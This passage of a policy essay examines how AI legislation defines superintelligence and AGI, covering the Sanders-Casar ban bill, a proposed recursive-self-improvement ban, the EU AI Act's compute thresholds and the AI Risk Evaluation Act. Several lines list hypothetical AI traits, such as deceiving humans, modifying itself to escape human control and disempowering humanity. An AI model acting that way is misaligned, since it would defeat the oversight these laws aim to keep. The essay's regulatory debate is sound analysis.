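The definition also leaves open which humans to compare the system with. In the earlier example with four tasks, the system beat typical adults at all of them, median practitioners at two and the best experts at none. Its developers would be committing a crime if the law meant typical adults, but not if it meant practitioners or experts, because the system did not beat either group at most of the tasks. A contract could leave this question to a panel, but developers who could go to prison need to know the answer before they start building.

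The bill goes further and would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six traits it lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The ban would cover possessing or funding such a system as well as developing or deploying it.

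Reason's main objection is that the bill would ban AI that people already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concedes that people could argue about whether AI "greatly" accelerates research at Anthropic, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. A program that runs a hundred experiments overnight automates part of AI research, and so does one that corrects a researcher's code. Some of the other traits look just as broad, since even a poker program deceives humans when it bluffs.

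Even if the sponsors mean to stop today's most advanced systems, that does not justify a definition that could also cover much weaker ones. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, so he presumably does not want to ban every program that helps with AI research.

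Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, even if they had done no harm. This objection is weaker, because governments already ban other dangerous things before they cause harm, such as privately held nuclear weapons. If superintelligence could disempower humanity, waiting for the harm would defeat the purpose of the law. But a nuclear weapon is much easier to recognise than a precursor to superintelligence, so the comparison supports banning a well-defined system more than it supports this list.

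Other critics object to the ban more than to the definition. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill partly addresses his objection by requiring the government to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American ban would apply even without them.

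President Trump now calls all AI "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill while his September order on the new name still applied, federal law could use nearly the same term for the technology that agencies are supposed to adopt and for technology that the bill bans anyone from building.

### A ban on AI that builds better AI

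In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He later said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority for the next Congress and might even get Republican support.

When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But Reason notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrower ban would not have to define what counts as beating humans at most tasks, but it would depend entirely on the hardest part of the list of precursors.

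A definition would have to separate what Casar wants to stop from what AI companies already do. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI writes most of the code, but people are still involved in most changes. Banning any AI contribution would stop nearly all the company's work, while banning only fully automated research would let the work continue until people had no part in it. Under the narrower ban, a company could stay within the law by paying someone to perform a trivial step.

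A law could set a limit on the pace of progress, as the company policies do. But a prosecutor would then have to prove how much AI had sped up a company's research, which even METR can only estimate within a wide range. It might be easier to regulate what a company does than what its system can do. For example, a law could require a named person to approve every large training run and to understand what the AI had changed. A company would at least know whether it had complied, although the approval could become a formality.

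### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI without mentioning AGI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Like the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, this one doesn't measure models against humans. It is meant to cover existing chatbots, whereas Sanders and Casar need a definition of superintelligence that excludes ordinary products.

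"Significant generality" is vague too, so the European Commission published guidelines in 2025 with a simpler test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program would not count, even if its training passed that threshold.

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold for their pause, but under the Act developers may still build models that exceed it. They have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. They can also argue that their model does not pose a systemic risk.

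An American proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, combines the two approaches. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Energy to establish the Advanced*, it defines superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and the potential to modify itself to escape human control. But the bill's duties apply only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system. They would have to let the Department of Energy test their systems, or pay at least $1 million a day if they deployed them without complying. The department would use the definition of superintelligence mainly to decide what to look for, so a mistake in it would not make anyone criminally liable.

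Companies can estimate the number of operations before they start training, which is the main advantage of using it as a measure. But it measures the computing used to train a model and only roughly predicts what the model can do. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. In five years, a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, well below the limit, would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ now. This would happen sooner if AI systems sped up the search for better algorithms.

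The EU's rules partly allow for this. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what the model can do. To designate a model this way, the Commission has to judge its abilities, but it can do so one model at a time and does not have to decide whether any of them is AGI.
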